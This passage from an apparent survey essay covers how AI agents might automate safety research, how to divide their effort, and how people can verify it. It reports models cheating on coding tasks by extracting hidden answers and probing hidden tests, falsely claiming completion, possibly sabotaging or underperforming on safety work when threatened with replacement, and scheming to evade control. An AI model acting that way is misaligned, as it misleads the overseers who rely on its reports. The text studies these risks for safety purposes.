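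Jan gave each area a score from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher score always means that AI could speed up the area more easily, so a high score on compute means that research needs little of it. He then multiplied each score by a weight for the factor's importance, added the results and divided by the total weight. For interpretability, the calculation is:

| Factor | What earns a high score | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
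|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | Short tasks | 1.0 | 7.62 | 7.62 |
| Insight or routine | Mostly engineering and routine work | 1.5 | 4.56 | 6.84 |
| Data | Many papers and much open code to learn from | 0.2 | 4.88 | 0.98 |
| Feedback | Clear signs of success or failure | 2.5 | 3.88 | 9.70 |
| Compute or labour | A shortage of labour, not compute, limits progress | 2.5 | 7.88 | 19.70 |
| Scheming | Scheming AI systems would do little damage | 0.4 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
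| Incentive | Companies want to automate the area | 0.5 | 3.88 | 1.94 |
| Total | | 8.6 | | 47.58 |

Interpretability's overall score is 5.53 (47.58 divided by 8.6), and more than 40% of its points come from the compute factor. The next table shows how all ten areas score on the four most heavily weighted factors, along with their overall scores, which use all seven factors.

| Area | Purpose | Task length | Insight or routine | Feedback | Compute or labour | Overall |
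|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | Capabilities | 7.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 6.62 | 7.35 |
| Efficiency | Capabilities | 6.12 | 6.23 | 9.12 | 5.25 | 7.09 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | 6.12 | 8.86 | 6.00 | 3.88 | 6.22 |
| Post-training | Capabilities | 5.00 | 6.75 | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.21 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Safety | 7.62 | 7.56 | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 |
| AI control | Safety | 6.25 | 6.06 | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 |
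| Interpretability | Safety | 7.62 | 4.56 | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 |
| Pre-training | Capabilities | 3.12 | 6.12 | 7.50 | 2.12 | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 4.00 | 5.00 | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 2.12 | 1.50 | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 |

The average score is 5.21 for safety areas and 6.45 for capabilities areas. Pre-training is the only capabilities area with a low score, because it needs so much compute that extra labour would help relatively little. It scores below three of the five safety areas.

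### How much to trust the scores

The scores are weighted averages of one person's ratings and those of AI models. Jan skimmed a sample of papers from each area, read AI-written reports on what its researchers do day to day, and rated the area himself. To judge how much insight an area needs, he had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate ten papers from it. He then asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for their own ratings and gave his own five thirds the weight of their average. An 8 from him and an average of 7 from the models would give about 7.6. The decimals come from this averaging and don't indicate precise measurement.

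Jan also interviewed one researcher as a pilot for a better study. He learned that asking about specific recent work was better than asking for ratings on an abstract scale from 1 to 10. This is a reason to doubt his own numbers, which are ratings on that kind of scale.

The weights are guesses too, and Jan says his conclusions are sensitive to them. Removing a factor and recalculating the averages from his scores can show how much the weights matter.

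| Version | Safety average | Capabilities average |
|---|---|---|
| All seven factors | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Without compute or labour | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| Without feedback | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Without scheming | 5.4 | 6.3 |

The compute factor does a lot to keep safety's scores close to those of capabilities research. Alignment theory gets 25 of its 34.8 weighted points from needing almost no compute, and without them its score falls from 4.0 to 1.6. Adding the factors together is a problem because research that needs little compute can benefit from many more agents only if the agents do it well. If they can't tell a good theory from a bad one, running ten thousand of them is not much of an advantage and could just produce more slop.

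A geometric mean, which Chen and colleagues used to combine benchmarks, would penalise such a severe weakness. With Jan's scores and weights, alignment theory would score 2.7, while interpretability would fall only slightly, from 5.5 to 5.2. Jan himself calls for a more sophisticated method than a weighted sum.

Safety research might not always need so little compute, either. Carlsmith points out that if ordinary pre-training turns out to produce scheming models, researchers may have to experiment with other forms of pre-training, which could quickly require a lot of compute. However, Jan notes that extra labour can save compute when it is used to design better experiments, which would help compute-heavy research.

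Feedback affects the forecast even more than compute does. Capabilities research averages 7.5 for feedback and safety research averages 3.4, and without this factor the two score almost the same. Jan and Carlsmith both emphasise feedback, but the forecast drew on Carlsmith's work when choosing its factors, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

To give agents better feedback, Jan wants researchers to turn more safety problems into ones with a measurable result. For instance, they could deliberately train models with a known fault so that agents can test methods for finding or removing it. He also suggests writing detailed research proposals, so that agents need to supply less of the insight. But a measurable result is only useful if it tracks something that matters. Interpretability researchers explained 40 to 60% of a behaviour, and agents could have spent years raising that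 percentage whether or not doing so mattered.

Removing scheming from the calculation makes less difference, and Jan says his conclusion stands without it. He gives it a low weight because he doesn't know whether it will be a problem. A commenter suggested treating scheming as two separate possibilities, and Jan agreed that a more sophisticated version of the calculation should do this. The factor shouldn't count at all if the agents aren't scheming, but it could matter far more than a weight of 0.4 implies if they are, since they might sabotage the research meant to catch them.

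The same commenter thinks that long tasks will slow down capabilities research more than the forecast assumes. Suppose a company has a model that does well on most tasks that take a week. The obvious way to test whether a new post-training method has improved it is to give it difficult tasks, but that now takes a very long time. The company must either work hard to speed up the test or find a quicker measure that predicts the result. The problem doesn't affect efficiency research, which holds a model's abilities constant while reducing its cost, and pre-training researchers can avoid it by measuring how well a model predicts text. The commenter expects the problem to grow in the other three capabilities areas.

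Safety researchers already face a version of this problem. The most direct way to learn whether an AI system is behaving well only until it can seize power would be to let it become powerful enough to do so and watch what happens. Nobody can run that test, so researchers use substitutes, many of which take much less time.

Jan was happy to defer to the commenter on task length but asked why capabilities tasks should be longer and whether this was true of every area. The commenter explained the problem with testing and decided it belonged under feedback, not task length.

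The objection would narrow the gap between capabilities and safety but not close it. If feedback in post-training, data generation and agent scaffolding were as poor as in the average safety area, the capabilities average would fall from 6.4 to about 5.8, which is above the safety average of 5.2. Short safety tests may also provide worse feedback than their length suggests, because a scheming model might behave well during an hour-long test and badly once it had real power.

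The forecast leaves out some considerations from the forum post on handing off research, including how well agents can work in parallel and how much an area would help with much stronger systems. Another commenter, Ben West, suggested adding a factor for how much an area benefits from quantity over quality. Many mediocre ideas for improving pre-training are probably of little use, but control researchers can use many examples of an attacker hiding a weakness in code, even if the attacks would only fool amateurs. Jan agreed that quantity helps AI control and thought it also helps dangerous-capability evaluations and, on the capabilities side, data generation. He didn't add the factor to the calculation but said it did not affect his conclusions.

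Research areas are also very broad. Interpretability includes both building faster tools and working out what it would mean to understand a model, and an agent could be good at the first and useless at the second. Jan acknowledges that some problems may be easier or harder to automate than their area as a whole. A developer choosing work for agents would learn more by scoring individual problems, and more still by giving agents a few of them and checking the results.

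The scores are more useful for comparing safety areas than for predicting when safety research will speed up. Dangerous-capability evaluations come first among the five, followed by AI control and interpretability, and this order holds when compute, feedback or scheming is left out of the scoring. Alignment theory is last or very nearly last each time. The order could still change if Jan's ratings are wrong. It also reflects only how easily AI could speed up each area, not how much each area improves safety. Dangerous-capability evaluations, for example, can show that a model is dangerous but don't make it safer.

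## How should the agents be divided among safety problems?

Dangerous-capability evaluations came first among the five safety areas in Jan's forecast, but a developer that gave all its agents to them would soon waste most of that labour. The first good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon might change the decision to release it, but the fiftieth probably won't, and the agents that wrote it could have worked on a problem nobody had touched. Developers therefore need to split their agents among several problems at once and decide how many to put on each.

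### Getting the same return everywhere

Under the usual economic rule for dividing a limited resource, the developer moves effort between areas until the last unit of effort reduces risk by the same amount in each. If an extra week of agent time would reduce risk more in interpretability than in evaluations, the developer should move some time to interpretability. The difference then shrinks, because the agents use up the best interpretability projects and drop the least valuable evaluation projects.

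*Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* applies this rule to human researchers and guesses that its readers should split about 50/50 between alignment and control. Others have used much the same reasoning to argue for eight times as much work on alignment as on control. People who agree on the rule can still disagree this much because it doesn't specify how much each area helps.

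The return on a piece of research also depends on what would have happened without it. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* describes a model in which safety work can be mostly useless for this reason. If researchers stop an AI system from misbehaving in a way the public would have noticed, they also remove a warning that would have led other people to do safety work. The early work mostly replaces that later effort. The argument doesn't apply to research with little effect on warning signs, such as very ambitious alignment projects or methods for verifying treaties.

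This makes it less valuable for a developer to assign agents to sycophancy, which product teams already have reasons to fix. The work still has some value, because some failures that serve as warnings do serious damage before anyone responds.

### Why reviewers' time may matter more than compute

The rule needs a unit of effort. If thousands of agents produce results faster than experts can check them, the developer should measure safety progress per hour of expert review rather than per unit of compute, because extra compute would only add more unread reports.

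Suppose the hypothetical developer with 100 safety chips has six experts who spend a total of 240 hours a week reviewing everything the agents produce. An evaluation result is worth 1 unit of safety progress and takes 2 hours to review. A theory result is worth 10 units but takes 40 hours, because the reviewer has to follow a long argument and look for what it leaves out. An hour of review therefore yields 0.5 units if spent on evaluations and 0.25 if spent on theory, so evaluations are the better use of the experts' time, even though each theory result is worth ten times as much.

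Ranking the problems by return on compute instead would favour theory. An evaluation result takes a day and uses one chip for the agent and four for the experiment, or five chip-days. If a theory result takes one agent 20 days and needs no experiment, it uses 20 chip-days. Theory then yields 0.5 units per chip-day, compared with 0.2 for evaluations. But this developer has 700 chip-days a week, and its experts would run out of time after 120 evaluation results, which use 600. Because review time runs out before compute does, the developer should divide its agents according to the return on review time.

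So far, the example suggests putting every agent on evaluations. That changes if evaluations become less useful as they accumulate. In the last column of this table, each evaluation result after the first 60 is worth only 0.4 units.

| How the experts spend the week | Evaluation results | Theory results | Total value if every evaluation is worth 1 | Total value if later evaluations are worth 0.4 |
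|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on evaluations | 120 | 0 | 120 | 84 |
| Half on each | 60 | 3 | 90 | 90 |
| All on theory | 0 | 6 | 60 | 60 |

After the sixtieth evaluation, another hour of reviewing evaluations yields 0.2 units, less than the 0.25 from an hour of theory work, so the developer does best by switching to theory at that point.

If someone finds a way to review a theory result in 10 hours, perhaps by having agents write the key steps as proofs that a program can check, theory would yield 1.0 units per hour of review, more than even the first evaluation. The same six experts could then review 24 theory results a week, worth 240 units. The two areas break even at 20 hours per theory result, so if a tool cut review only from 40 hours to 25, the first 60 evaluations would still yield more per hour than theory. A project that makes other research easier to review can be very valuable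 even if it produces no safety results itself.

Real developers don't have such exact numbers. Nobody knows what a theory result is worth until someone has reviewed it, and most might be worth nothing while one is worth 500. Reviewers also can't switch freely between areas. Someone who can spot a faulty test in two hours may not be able to judge a proof at all, so a company might have plenty of reviewers for evaluations but too few for theory.

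Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that problems with evaluating research can also slow capabilities work, though these problems matter less where feedback is clear.

### The Alignment Roadmap

The most detailed published division of safety work is the *Alignment Roadmap* (July 2026) by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen. It supplements AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends how governments should handle advanced AI and in which action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt and Larsen also co-wrote *AI 2040*, but they wrote the roadmap for a world with much less time, assuming that a company willing to make major sacrifices for safety leads its rivals by one to twelve months.

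They call the roadmap a very rough draft, ask people to read it as internal research notes, and are far from confident that it would work. With so little time, they think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome. The plan is meant to make the best use of limited resources, and they expect companies to do something much less reasonable.

The roadmap divides safety research into six areas:

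| Area | Examples of the work |
|---|---|
| Studying misaligned models | Create models that scheme or resemble schemers, then test ways to detect or correct them |
| Making AI better at safety work | Improve how models judge arguments, weigh evidence and handle research that people find hard to check |
| General science of AI behaviour | Study how models learn and generalise, whether their written reasoning is faithful, and what happens inside them |
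| Demonstrating capabilities | Show governments and other companies what current systems can do |
| Buying time | Develop ways to verify international agreements, or persuade governments to slow down less careful developers |
| Control | Limit the damage an AI system could do if it were trying to cause harm |

Greenblatt and Larsen use the term "misalignment analogies" for the misaligned models that researchers study. They expect about half the value of this research to come from models that start scheming without anyone training them to, although researchers may rig the training to make this more likely. They expect about a third to come from more abstract analogies. In one existing experiment, for example, a model expresses conservative political views only when it is confident that the user is conservative. The model isn't scheming, but like a schemer, it behaves differently depending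 on whom it thinks it is talking to. They expect the last sixth to come from models that researchers have directly trained to act like schemers. These are easier to make, but a method that works on them may fail on a real schemer.

Those fractions are a low-confidence guess about value, and a developer shouldn't divide effort in the same proportions. If agents can produce hundreds of varied abstract analogies but only a few natural schemers, an extra week spent on the analogies might achieve more, even though natural schemers are worth more in total.

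The roadmap also gives one division of effort for the present and another for after AI has sped up research labour about threefold. In the later period, safety research and putting its results into practice are the most important uses of AI labour. Work on making agents fit to take over more decisions grows over that period. Buying time matters throughout, but agents may not directly help much with some of that work, such as surveillance technology, until they are considerably more capable. A company that assigned many agents to it too early might therefore achieve little.

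The areas would also require very different work from reviewers. Greenblatt and Larsen think people could verify much of the technical work on buying time, or test it by having one team attack a tool while another defends it. Much of the general science has no standard test, so researchers have to judge it case by case. Greenblatt and Larsen also expect that, as long as people insist on checking the research, their ability to understand it will eventually limit progress more than the agents' abilities do. In the example, progress would then depend more on the six reviewers than on the hundred chips.

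The later split rests on many assumptions, including that nobody has yet caught a model scheming, that models do some of their thinking in a form people can't read, and that interpretability has produced useful tools but no great advance. A developer in a different situation should divide its agents differently. For example, if tests on misaligned models proved useless, Greenblatt and Larsen would either give up on the aim those tests serve or move to methods that there is good reason to trust in advance. The method they find most promising is keeping a model's reasoning readable, so that it can't scheme without people noticing. It would be worse if the tests didn't work but everyone believed they did, because then nobody would have a reason to move the agents.

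For *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025), Anthropic asked members of its Alignment Science team to describe problems they considered important, then sorted the answers into categories. These include measuring capabilities and alignment, understanding what models are "thinking", control, scalable oversight, and resistance to attacks such as jailbreaks. Anthropic calls the list a "tasting menu" and doesn't rank the problems or say how much effort each should get. It wasn't working on all of them itself.

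The two documents agree on much, including the need for better tests of alignment and better ways to tell whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached an answer. Anthropic gives more space to jailbreaks, which are already a problem for companies with products to protect. The roadmap includes buying time and training AI to reason better about conceptual questions, which are not categories on Anthropic's list. The documents differ partly because Anthropic was suggesting projects to outside researchers in 2025, while Greenblatt and Larsen were planning for a company that will soon rely on agents for most of its safety research.

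### Should developers train AI to reason better about conceptual questions?

The hardest choice in the roadmap concerns conceptual reasoning, which agents need to judge, for example, whether an argument for a system's safety is sound. Greenblatt and Larsen want to train and test this skill with hard problems whose answers people can check afterwards. A model could try to rediscover known results in physics or economics, or design a rocket that engineers then build and launch without testing it first. It could also propose strategies for AI using only what people knew in 2005, and researchers could judge which ones make sense in hindsight. Greenblatt and Larsen hope that training on conceptual physics will also make a model better at conceptual safety research.

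AI systems' philosophical competence could lag behind skills that are easier to train, such as coding, without a deliberate effort to develop it. One *AI 2040* author concedes that developing it may be very difficult and may not happen by default, and wishes the team had thought about it more carefully.

Better conceptual reasoning could also let a developer stop building more capable models earlier. Suppose the developer needs agents that can judge safety arguments as well as human experts. If that ability lags behind others, the developer has to keep building more capable models until one is good enough, and by then the model may also be very good at deceiving people. If the ability comes sooner, a weaker model will be enough, and the developer will have more of its lead time left to test that model.

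But this is also capabilities research, as Greenblatt and Larsen acknowledge. A model that can tell promising theories of alignment from bad ones may be able to do the same for training methods. If reasoning skills transfer from physics to safety, as hoped, they would probably transfer to capabilities research too.

The training helps only if it speeds up safety research more than capabilities research. Suppose a dangerous system is 12 months away at the current pace, and the training speeds up safety research by a factor *s* and capabilities research by a factor *c*. The system then arrives after 12/*c* months. By then, the developer has made as much safety progress as it would have made in 12 × *s*/*c* months without the training.

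| Safety speedup (*s*) | Capabilities speedup (*c*) | Months until the system arrives | Safety progress, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 10.9 | 16.4 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 10.9 | 12.0 |
| 1.05 | 1.1 | 10.9 | 11.5 |

The training helps only if it speeds up safety more than capabilities. Even in the second row, where safety progress stays the same, governments have a month less to prepare. And if the developer publishes its method, rivals can use it to speed up their capabilities research without doing any extra safety work.

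Supporters can reply that capabilities researchers would have done much of this work later anyway, so doing it now changes very little about when agents gain the ability. But then it also does less for safety. The reply is strongest if safety research gets the ability when it matters and capabilities research gains little from having it early.

Training a model to reason better could also help it scheme. It might reflect on its goals and discover that they conflict with what its developers want, or think of better ways to fool their tests. This would be especially bad if the model was already misaligned but too incoherent to have noticed. But a schemer also has to hide its reasoning and communicate in secret, and training in philosophy or physics may do little for those skills. That is a reason to do the training soon, while models still do much of their reasoning in readable text and are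 poor at hiding it.

Whether this reduces risk depends on what the company does with the better model. If it uses the improvement to stop building stronger systems sooner, the case for the training is fairly good. If it keeps scaling until a fixed date, it gets a model that is better at strategy and just as capable otherwise, which might make the model more dangerous. If experts still check every result, their available time may limit progress however well the agents reason. Company leaders or a government could also use an AI system's skill at strategy to seize power, and human oversight wouldn't prevent this if they controlled the oversight.

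Waterman, a forum commenter, suggests that less risky work could be just as productive and perhaps more tractable. One option is to systematically study what models learn in midtraining, the stage between pre-training and post-training. Another is to solve evaluation awareness, the problem that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Both could make agents more trustworthy without directly making them better at strategy. But an honest agent with poor judgement can still produce a bad theory, so this work would reduce but not eliminate the need for conceptual training.

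Training a model on narrow skills is easier to defend than training it to think better in general. An agent that finds the weak step in a safety argument could cut the time needed to review a theory result from 40 hours to 10 without being good at inventing training methods. The developer could first train a small model and compare its gains on safety tasks with its gains on capabilities tasks. Small models may be a poor guide to large ones, but if the small model improved more at capabilities research, that would be a good reason not to go further.

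### What people can prepare now

Much of the work people do now will lose value if agents can soon do it faster. Preparing problems for agents should hold its value longer, because more capable agents will get more out of a well-prepared problem.

Writing research proposals is the preparation that takes the least effort. Jan recommends them to supply insight that agents lack, but they can also save review time. A proposal for the deception test described earlier might explain which kinds of false claim matter most and what result would change a decision about releasing the model. It could also list the ways a test might appear to work when it doesn't. If an expert writes down "check that the model knew the task had failed" in 2026, later reviewers won't have to think of it, and agents can check it themselves before submitting their work.

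Test environments take longer to build. Greenblatt and Larsen think that building them and their evaluations could be most of the difficulty in the methods their plan relies on. A good environment has a known answer. Anthropic suggests environments like this for studying how to supervise a model with a flawed score. Researchers start with a correct way to score the model's answers, which they would not have in real life. They can then measure how much closer a technique brings the flawed score to the correct one, and agents can try to raise that number.

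Agents can build many of these environments too, if people first set up a reliable process for it. Someone still has to check that the environments measure the right thing, because a developer that believes a faulty test may be worse off than one with no test. A company can also plan the tests it would need to run before giving agents more authority, and try early versions on current models. Those tests will involve a lot of grading by hand, so the company has to find and train graders in advance.

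Records of failed experiments could be just as useful, but researchers rarely publish them. An agent that reads only published papers may spend a week on an idea that three groups have already abandoned. A useful record includes what the researchers tried, what happened and why they stopped. The reason for stopping matters most, because an idea that failed on a small model in 2024 might work on a larger one, while one with a mistake in its logic won't. Such records would also give agents examples of deciding when to abandon a line of research and when to try another, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did badly.

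Researchers should keep some of this material private, though. Greenblatt and Larsen want to test conceptual ability by seeing whether models can rediscover unpublished ideas, and once an idea is online, a model may remember it instead of rediscovering it. A group with 50 failed experiments could give agents 40 to learn from and keep 10 as a test, asking the agents to predict each result before they see it.

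None of this helps people who can't run the agents. Waterman lists access to compute and to models at or near the frontier among the first requirements for automated safety research. A university group that had excellent proposals but lacked both would have to persuade a company to run the proposals, and the company's staff would decide which were worth the compute.

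## How can people tell whether the agents' research is sound?

Careful proposals and test environments achieve little if nobody can tell whether the agents' answers are right. Suppose the agents in the earlier example report that a new model almost never falsely claims to have finished a task. The researcher who wrote the brief has to decide whether to believe them. The report could be wrong because the agents made a mistake, tried to win her approval, or tried to mislead her.

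### Slop, pleasing the grader and sabotage

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute) gives an example of an honest mistake. An agent saves a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose. If the tested model sees the name, it can work out that it is being tested and behave better than usual. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer would be unlikely to look for it. If the deception test had this fault, the agents' report would be slop, but it would look sound even to the agents.

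Agents that want approval cause a different problem. They may have learned in training that reviewers accept clean results more readily than messy ones, so they leave out forty tasks on which the model's honesty was hard to judge. Approval is their only aim, so if the researcher had been hoping to find deception, the agents would have left out different tasks.

Scheming agents might want the company to release the new model because it shares their aims, so they might deliberately test it on tasks where they expect it to be honest. Their report could then be misleading even if every sentence in it were true.

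An honest agent will help to find its own mistakes. If it has tested a model, for example, the researcher can ask it to list every way the model could have recognised that it was being tested. If she doesn't think of that question, a reviewer with a different background might. Asking is less useful with an agent that seeks approval, because it may also expect to please her by saying that it checked and found no problems. Changing what earns approval helps more, for instance by scoring the agent on results it can't see or affect. Neither questions nor better scoring are enough against a saboteur, which will have chosen flaws that are hard to find and may do honest work whenever it suspects a test. The researcher then needs checks by people, or by models she has separate reasons to trust, and she shouldn't use the agent for work she can't check.

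Training agents on reviewers' complaints can reduce errors while making a larger share of those that remain undetectable to reviewers. Suppose a thousand reports contain 100 errors, and reviewers can spot 80 of them. The developer trains its agents on the reviewers' complaints, which removes 90% of those 80 errors and none of the other 20. That leaves 28 errors, 20 of which reviewers can't spot. Reviewers see a tenfold drop in errors, but the actual drop is less than fourfold. Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to have this effect wherever human judgement is unreliable.

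Current models sometimes cheat and overclaim. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. Rates on ordinary research are probably lower, since an agent with a solvable task has less reason to cheat.

There is much less evidence of sabotage. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models don't appear to sabotage research on their own, though some have shown signs of secretly underperforming. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes one way to look for sabotage. A model plays a research assistant inside an AI company and gets tasks that serve either safety research or an ordinary aim, such as better maths performance.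 In some versions, the model also faces the threat of replacement. If it does worse only when the work is for safety, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation.

### How cheating distorts a score

A clear numerical score doesn't prove that an agent did the work. In June 2026, METR (2026), the non-profit that had reviewed Anthropic's risk report, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

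METR had to decide how to count these attempts, and the choice mattered more than anything else in the measurement.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

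All three estimates come from the same attempts by the same model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the highest equals nearly seven weeks of full-time work. A developer might give agents projects lasting more than a month if it believed the highest estimate, or a day's work at a time if it believed the lowest.

None of the three rules solves the problem. Counting a shortcut as a failure can understate the agent's ability, because the agent might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. Leaving it out removes all the data for several of the long, most informative tasks, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide. The rules also apply only to cheating that METR detected.

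METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not much more capable than its best competitors. It was also somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If later models seem to misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, since those models may have learned to hide it. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

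The same difficulty affects any score that agents try to improve. If detected cheating falls from 10% of attempts to 1%, the agents may have become more honest or better at hiding their cheating, and the score alone can't show which.

### Why agreement among agents proves little

If ten human teams study a question separately and reach the same answer, that is usually good evidence, because they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Agreement among ten copies of one model is weaker evidence, because the copies have the same training and parameters and might well make the same mistake. For example, if the system that graded answers during training was biased, every copy learned from the biased grades.

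Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers by AI agents, each presenting evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. Readers who treat the papers as independent will be far too confident in their conclusion, even if none of the papers contains a mistake.

Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the new model is scheming. Each of ten papers reports a test that an honest model always passes and a schemer passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a schemer passes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts, so ten passes reduce the developer's estimate to about 0.02%.

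Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that a schemer passes every test if it is. A schemer then has about a 10% chance of passing all ten tests, and the suspicion falls only to about 2.5%, a hundred times higher than in the previous case. Even a thousand papers of the same kind couldn't reduce it below 2.4%, because they would all fail together if the theory were wrong. A single paper that tested the theory, or didn't rely on it, would help more.

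The assumptions that papers share can be hard to identify. Two papers that use the same interpretability method clearly both depend on it, but others may depend on a belief that nobody has thought to question. An assumption can also stop being true. If the next model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that relied on the assumption that models wouldn't do this would become unreliable at once.

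People share assumptions too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, which Bowkis and colleagues cite as an example of how a whole field can be wrong. That mistake was tolerable because experiments eventually corrected it. But a developer that wrongly concludes a powerful model is safe may release it, and could discover the mistake only when the model causes a catastrophe.

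### Judging the work and judging the agent

People rarely judge research only by reading it. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output, such as a paper, from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a textbook on string theory may still trust it because physics professors wrote it. A researcher reading a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer.

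Carlsmith thinks this kind of evidence may be harder to get for AI agents. If so, people who can judge human alignment research well enough may still be unable to judge the same research from an agent, because they would have to rely on the paper alone.

People could get help from other AI systems, which might break a long argument into steps, criticise each other's work or debate its weak points. Carlsmith thinks this help probably has limits. A large group of people untrained in physics probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, even if they divided it into small questions and listened to AI systems debate the answers. But agents only need to match the best human experts to be very useful, and work at that level should be much easier to check than a superintelligence's.

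People can evaluate an agent's research process by studying how it behaves on problems where they can check its work and asking whether it will behave the same way on problems where they can't. For example, if an agent honestly reports its failures on a thousand experiments, people have some reason to trust its account of a theory nobody can test. They can also look for evidence inside the model.

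A scheming agent could deliberately create that record by being honest on all thousand experiments, then lie only about the theory. People would then have to rely mainly on the work itself, which Carlsmith thinks is safer for experiments and formal proofs than for conceptual research. He considers three ways to proceed. Developers could use agents that aren't schemers, perhaps because they have no long-term goals. They could find ways to detect and prevent scheming. As a last resort, they could use possible schemers for work that they can check very thoroughly, while closing off other ways for the agents to do harm. He finds this last option frightening and would want it to be temporary, with the agents' work used to help rule out scheming in later systems.

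He is hopeful because developers can start with experimental research and use it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. Suppose experts know the answers to 200 difficult questions and a group of non-experts doesn't. Agents can try many forms of debate and measure which ones help the non-experts most. They can also study what happens inside models when they give misleading answers. If a method keeps working as the questions become less like ordinary science, people have some reason to use it for conceptual research.

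The argument depends on how far such results carry over to questions that nobody can judge, where, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can directly measure whether a method works. Dividing a hard question into parts may also leave some parts that experts disagree about. Even if every part gets a good answer, existing forms of debate don't provide a good way to combine uncertain answers that rest on the same assumptions, which is necessary for judging whether a model is safe. These problems are reasons to study evaluation early, as Carlsmith wants agents to do, but they also make it less certain that the work will succeed in time.

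### Will early AI systems mostly produce slop?

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), John Wentworth argues that the main danger from early AI systems is convincing but worthless research. He thinks these systems probably won't be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe themselves, and that the catastrophic danger comes later, from the superintelligence they are supposed to help people align.

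In the path to disaster that Wentworth considers most likely, a company asks an early AI system how to make superintelligence safe and gets an answer that looks fine. Nobody can test the answer on a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives. The company's safety team, which has worked only on much weaker models, thinks the answer is right, and the company goes ahead. Wentworth compares this to AI-generated pictures of baby peacocks with tiny fanned-out tails. Real chicks look nothing like that, but someone who has never seen one can't tell.

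He also explains why some obvious precautions could fail. If the team asks the system to criticise its own proposal, the system may find arguments that satisfy these particular researchers, because that is much easier than solving the problem. Even if they establish that the system isn't scheming, its proposal can still be wrong. If they devise a test to distinguish real solutions from slop, he expects it to measure something other than what they intended, as often happens when researchers don't understand a field well. Adding more generations of AI between the early system and superintelligence doesn't help either, since each generation has to solve the problem for the next.

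Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of AI control, accepted that Wentworth had described the field's main limitations reasonably well. But he didn't think they justified giving control less than, say, 20% of safety research effort. He thought it was clearly useful to stop early systems from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale. He also wants control research to find ways to get useful work from schemers, and supports separate work on getting useful work from systems that aren't scheming.

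About eight months later, Wentworth replied that he and Shlegeris had identified their disagreement but hadn't argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Whoever is right, ruling out scheming wouldn't show that the agents' research was sound.

Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025) responds more directly to the worry about slop. Clymer thinks graders can train agents to be good researchers without knowing the answers to the research questions. Graders would score agents on whether they update on evidence and identify the important uncertainties. They should use questions they have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, so that agents don't just learn to agree with them. Developers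 could also train several agents in slightly different ways and combine their advice. The aim is for agents to reach better conclusions than people would, even if they keep some human biases.

Clymer acknowledges that this fails if the agents learn to look reasonable instead of trying to find the truth, or if they are seriously misaligned for other reasons. A commenter objected that slop is hard to distinguish from good work because its faults are subtle, and that finding a model's mistakes in maths can take longer than doing the maths from scratch. Clymer replied that the training would also teach agents to find subtle mistakes, to the extent that people can identify them. That would help, but it doesn't address Wentworth's concern about the mistakes that people can't identify.

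### Repeating the research

The simplest check is to do the research again. If the researcher reruns the agents' code and gets the same numbers, the agents didn't invent them. She can learn more by giving the original brief to a second team that can't see the first team's code and must build its own deception test. If the teams' results differ, one team may have a bug in its code or have made an odd choice. The teams can also run both tests on another model to see whether the result is peculiar to the first.

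Repeating a study works best when the second team is unlikely to share the first team's mistakes. A copy of the same agent might, for example, give its files the same revealing names. A model from a different developer would be better. For a few important projects, people would be better still, though they are slow.

Even a perfect replication can't show that the original experiment measured the right thing. The misleading interpretability results mentioned earlier could have been replicated many times.

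### Planting errors

A developer can test its reviewers by secretly putting errors into sound research. It mixes the altered projects with unaltered ones, asks the reviewers which were altered, and counts how many errors they find and how many unaltered projects they wrongly suspect.

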